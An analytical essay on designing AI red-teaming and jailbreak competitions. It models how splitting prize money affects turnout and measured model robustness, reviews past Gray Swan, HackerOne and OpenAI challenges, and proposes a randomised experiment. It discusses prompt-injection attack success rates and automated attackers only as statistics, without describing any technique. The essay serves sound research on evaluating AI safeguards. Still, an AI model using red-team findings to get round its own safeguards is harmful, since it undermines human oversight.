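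Developers have also begun to automate attacks. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it repeatedly attack other models, which learned to defend themselves. OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection.

If an automated attacker has already found the weaknesses that most people would find, a public challenge is useful mainly for finding the ones the attacker missed. Unusual skill then becomes more valuable, and an ordinary entrant is less likely to succeed. In the race example, the four-way split lost only a few entrants when an ordinary entrant's chance of success was 10%, but lost all of them when it was 2%. An organiser who pays the first person to break a model already tested this way may therefore need to keep the prize large, even if splitting worked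 well on earlier models.

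## How splitting changes what a contest says about a model's robustness

If nobody breaks a model during a challenge, the model may be hard to break, or too few capable people may have tried. Splitting the prize money makes the second explanation more likely, so a developer can get a better result without changing the model.

### An unchanged model looks safer

In the running example with a $1,000 outside option, a single $100,000 challenge attracts 4.6 entrants on average, and each of four $25,000 challenges attracts 3.2. Suppose any one entrant has a 30% chance of breaking a given model. For comparison, about 26% of the people in the Arena's November 2026 challenge achieved a break of some kind.

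If people decide independently whether to enter, turnout follows a Poisson distribution. A model then survives, meaning nobody breaks it, with probability

*e*^(−0.3*n*) = (*Jw*/*R*)^0.3,

where *n* is the average number of entrants in each challenge, *J* the number of challenges, *w* the outside option and *R* the total budget. The chance that a given challenge attracts nobody at all is *Jw*/*R*.

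| Challenges | Entrants in each | Chance that a model survives | Chance that a given challenge is empty | Chance that at least one is empty | Share of surviving models that nobody tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 25% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 38% | 4% | 15% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 50% | 10% | 65% | 20% |
| 37 | 1.0 | 74% | 37% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

With ten challenges, a model has an even chance of surviving, and one in five survivors survived because nobody entered. With 37 challenges, where total entry peaks, half of the survivors were never tested.

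These figures apply only if people work equally hard under every arrangement, but the strongest entrants may do much less for a smaller prize. If each hour of work carries the same independent chance of a break, someone who halves their hours has a 16% chance of breaking the model instead of 30%. A model in one of four challenges then survives 59% of the time.

The figures in the first row also depend on everyone in the single challenge attempting every model. If each of the 4.6 people attacks only one of the four models, chosen at random, a given model faces 1.2 people on average and survives 71% of the time. The single challenge exposes each model to more people than the split does only if its entrants try more than 2.8 of the four models on average. An organiser can check the logs afterwards to see how many models entrants tried.

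Splitting also makes models harder to compare. Suppose two models are equally easy to break. In separate challenges, there is a 47% chance that only one survives, because different numbers of people attack them. In a single challenge where everyone attempts both, the chance is 31%, because low turnout helps both models equally.

Unequal prizes also bias the results in favor of the model with the smaller prize. With exclusive prizes of $75,000 and $25,000, two identical models would survive 27% and 38% of the time. A developer who cut its prize from $25,000 to $5,000 would raise its model's chance of survival from 38% to 62% without improving the model. At $1,000, nobody would enter, so the model would certainly survive. A developer who mainly wants a reassuring result therefore has a reason to pay less.

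### What an organiser needs to report

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates, the share of attacks that work, can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. For example, they imagine a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample wouldn't make that comparison valid. It is a similar mistake to compare a model that survived a $100,000 challenge with one that survived a $25,000 challenge, unless the organisers publish enough to adjust for the difference.

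#### How many people tried

Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be fragile or robust. Each entrant has a 30% chance of breaking a fragile model and a 3% chance of breaking a robust one. If the model survives one of four challenges and the developer doesn't know the turnout, the probability that it is robust rises from 50% to 70%. If the developer then learns the turnout, the probability becomes 50% with no entrants, 73% with three, and 93% with eight.

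Organisers count entrants in different ways, which changes the success rate. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day AI red-teaming event with 11 tasks in September 2025 (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*). Of the 504 registrants, 74 people or teams solved the last task. That is 15% of those who registered, 34% of those who solved at least one task, and 44% of the 170 who opened the last task. Only the third figure estimates the chance that someone who tries the last task will solve it.

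Bozdemir and colleagues call a player active only after a first success, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. By that definition, a challenge in which nobody broke the model would have no active players, however many people tried. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that block harmful requests and answers, uses a better test, based on what people attempted whether or not it worked. It excludes people from its count of red-teaming queries if the filter refused 5% or less of their queries, since they may have joined for some other purpose.

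#### Who they were and how long they worked

In the HackerOne event, success on the last task varied greatly with entrants' records. Among players who solved at least ten tasks, 59% solved the last one, compared with one of the 46 others who opened it. If those rates applied elsewhere, a task would go unsolved about 7% of the time after attempts by three people from the first group, and 94% of the time after attempts by three from the second. These figures slightly overstate the gap, because solving the last task helped some players reach ten. Still, knowing that three people attempted a task is of little use without some account of their past results.

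Hours are harder to establish than attendance. For the bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne and invited 405 people, chosen partly for their experience and available time. It estimated that 183 took part. It paid active participants $50 for each survey response about their hours, telling them that the payment didn't depend on the answer, and arrived at an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active person, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 41. Even an estimate this uncertain is far more informative than the number of registrations alone.

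An hour of work with AI tools may also achieve more than an hour without them. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that security teams with AI assistance solved Hack The Box tasks faster, although the top human team completed more of them. The 2025 Arena challenge required people to write every submission by hand, so hours spent on it are not comparable with hours spent on a contest that allows automation. Organisers therefore need to publish their rule on tools alongside the time people spent.

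#### The prize and the rules

Readers need to know how the prize money was divided as well as the total, because a single $100,000 prize and 100 prizes of $1,000 attract different people. They also need to know whether entrants could join other challenges simultaneously and what counted as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, people could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

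Instructions can change results even when nothing else changes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises, one of them Gray Swan's, into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each version against five models. Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. Medium-length instructions led to fewer successful attacks than short or long ones.

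Human entrants may react differently from an AI attacker, so these effects may not be the same size for them. But if four developers each wrote the instructions for a separate challenge, the instructions would differ in ways that a single challenge avoids. An organiser who splits the prize money can prevent this by using the same instructions for all four challenges.

The organiser should also report how long each model was available. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 Arena challenge near the end. According to Gray Swan's (2025) published results, people broke o3 349 times in about 14,000 attempts, and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,613 times in 110,000. The success rate was higher on o3, at 2.5% against 1.5%, although the count of breaks makes o3 look more than four times as robust. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the competition's research paper, warns that the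 late start may have inflated o3's rate, presumably because entrants already had attacks that worked on other models. A count of breaks favours a model that few people attack, just as splitting does, and using a success rate doesn't fully correct for this.

### What past competitions reveal

The record of AI red-teaming competitions contains some useful figures on money and attendance. Three competitions allow a rough comparison:

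| Competition | Prize pool | Participants | Prize money per participant | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 people | About $86 | 161 people won money, and the top ten took 31% of it |
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 people | $86 | The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of successful attacks |
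| OpenAI's challenge on Kaggle | $500,000 | More than 600 teams | At most $833 per team | Judges chose a top ten |

The figures for the first competition come from Gray Swan and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and those for the second from Dziemian and colleagues. The third row comes from a press release by Holistic AI, whose entry was among the ten the judges selected. The teams studied a model whose weights OpenAI had released publicly.

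Organisers have split the prize pool within a single challenge in different ways. In its *Dangerous Reasoning* challenge, Gray Swan put $15,000 of a $20,800 pool into leaderboards for the most breaks in each weekly wave. For a small contest linked to the DEF CON 33 security conference, it offered four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges.

Even the largest prize pools may offer little to any one person. In the spring 2025 competition, first place on the overall leaderboard paid $2,000, about 1.2% of the pool. The top earner across all categories came fourth on that leaderboard and received $9,262, or 5.4%. A red-teamer with a $40,000 offer elsewhere would have had no financial reason to enter.

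The leaders in that competition may also have run out of things to break. The top five each finished with 924 different breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. There were 22 models and 44 target behaviours, and two of the models arrived late, so 924 was probably close to the maximum. We can therefore learn little from the final scores about how the five differed in skill, or how much more they could have done for a larger prize.

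#### Why the record can't isolate the effect

In the two Gray Swan competitions in the table, a prize pool 4.3 times as large drew about 4.3 times as many people, which seems to be direct evidence on the effect of prize size. If attendance were proportional to prize money, splitting a budget four ways would give each challenge a quarter of the people and leave total attendance unchanged. But the entry formula predicts only about 1.5 more people for a prize 4.3 times as large.

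But the competitions differed in many ways besides money. The larger one lasted a month and the smaller one three weeks. The larger one let people attack models directly in a chat, while the smaller one was limited to indirect attacks.

Gray Swan gave people reasons to join the larger competition besides its prizes for newcomers, including fast-tracked job interviews for the top ten. According to an early announcement, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, people could also win one of five Apple laptops, and inviting friends improved their chances. This offer could have increased participation considerably without attracting anyone who could break a robust model.

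The early announcement put the prize pool at more than $130,000, and Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* reports that it rose to $170,000 after the competition had started. Some people had presumably decided to enter before the increase, so the final total overstates the prize they were responding to.

Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and other prizes from November 1 to December 14, 2025. The smaller, $40,000 competition ran on the same platform in the same quarter, and some red-teamers may have chosen the larger prize. These contests are the closest example on record of parallel challenges, but they tested different skills and did not split a fixed budget.

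Later competitions have the same difficulty because entrants' other options keep changing. CrowdStrike ended its $100,000 challenge on September 29, 2026, three weeks before IPI Black opened with three times the money. Ticong reported OpenAI's higher bug bounties on November 4, two days after the last scheduled release of IPI Black scenarios. If fewer experts enter the next Arena competition, the missing ones may have gone to OpenAI, whatever Gray Swan does with its prizes.

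Some contests also offer academic standing. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) notes that the challenge was one of four official competitions at an academic security conference. Researchers might enter such a contest for much less prize money than they would want elsewhere.

Comparing many competitions with statistical controls for length, difficulty and timing would remove some of these differences, but sponsors' choice of prize could still bias the comparison. Sponsors may offer more when they expect many entrants, which would make large prizes seem to attract more people than they do. They may also offer more when a model is so robust that they fear nobody will enter, which would make large prizes seem to attract fewer people than they do.

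### An experiment that could isolate it

An organiser could measure the effect of splitting by choosing at random, in each round, whether to put the money into one challenge covering four targets or four exclusive challenges with one target each. Every round would have the same budget, length, instructions and judges, with its four targets drawn at random from a common pool. The organiser should announce the arrangement only when the round opens, so that entrants can't save their time for the kind they prefer.

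The number of rounds depends on how small a change the organiser wants to detect. Suppose the aim is to detect the predicted fall from 4.61 to 3.22 entrants per challenge. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If turnout follows a Poisson distribution, its variance equals its mean, and the number of challenges needed in each arm of the experiment is

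(1.96 + 0.84)² · (4.61 + 3.22)/(4.61 − 3.22)² ≈ 32.

A round with four challenges supplies four of the 32 at once, so the organiser would need 32 rounds with a single challenge and eight with four, or 40 in all. At $100,000 a round, the prizes would total $4 million.

Real turnout would probably vary more than this. A public holiday or a rival contest would affect all four challenges in a round, so their entry counts would tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.2 between those counts, 32 challenges in groups of four would give only as much information as 20 independent ones. If turnout also varied from round to round with twice the Poisson variance, the experiment would need about twice as many rounds.

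#### A cheaper version

Predicted turnout depends on the budget divided by the outside option, so the organiser can shrink both in proportion. If a task takes an hour and entrants could earn $40 in that time, a $4,000 budget should attract the same 4.6 people as a $100,000 budget does when the outside option is $1,000. Forty rounds would then cost $160,000. Small stakes may not attract the experts who matter most, but the rounds would still test whether entry responds to splitting as the formula predicts.

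Frequent rounds are also essential. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition ran once in late 2025 and five more times by August 2026. At that pace, 40 rounds would take more than five years, and the models, attacks and people would all have changed by then. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* releases new challenges every Wednesday, so a platform like it could run 40 rounds in under ten months.

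Randomising people instead of rounds would be faster still. The organiser could divide registered red-teamers into two groups at random, then offer one group a single challenge and the other group four smaller ones during the same two weeks. Rival contests and holidays would then affect both groups equally. But people who share a chat channel would soon discover that others had a different offer, and some would object.

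#### What to count

Hobbyists could hide the effect. If another 100 of them entered every challenge regardless of the prize, random variation in their number would raise the number of challenges needed in each arm from 32 to about 850. An organiser should therefore list proven experts before the experiment and record which of them enter each round.

Suppose the list has 40 experts, and each enters 50% of single-challenge rounds. If splitting reduced that rate to 40%, about ten rounds of each kind would be enough to detect the drop, provided the experts decided independently. This design tests the main worry about splitting, that the most skilled people will stay away. It can't show whether new experts would emerge, so the organiser should count strong newcomers separately.

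The prediction about total entry is easier to check. The formula gives 4.6 entrants in a round with one challenge and 12.9 in a round with four, so a handful of rounds should be enough to show the difference unless there are so many hobbyists that they obscure it. The effect on measured robustness is much harder to observe directly. Even if every result were independent, the organiser would need about 200 models in each arm to detect a rise in survival from 25% to 38%. The organiser could get an answer much sooner by counting the experts and their hours and calculating the effect on survival from those.
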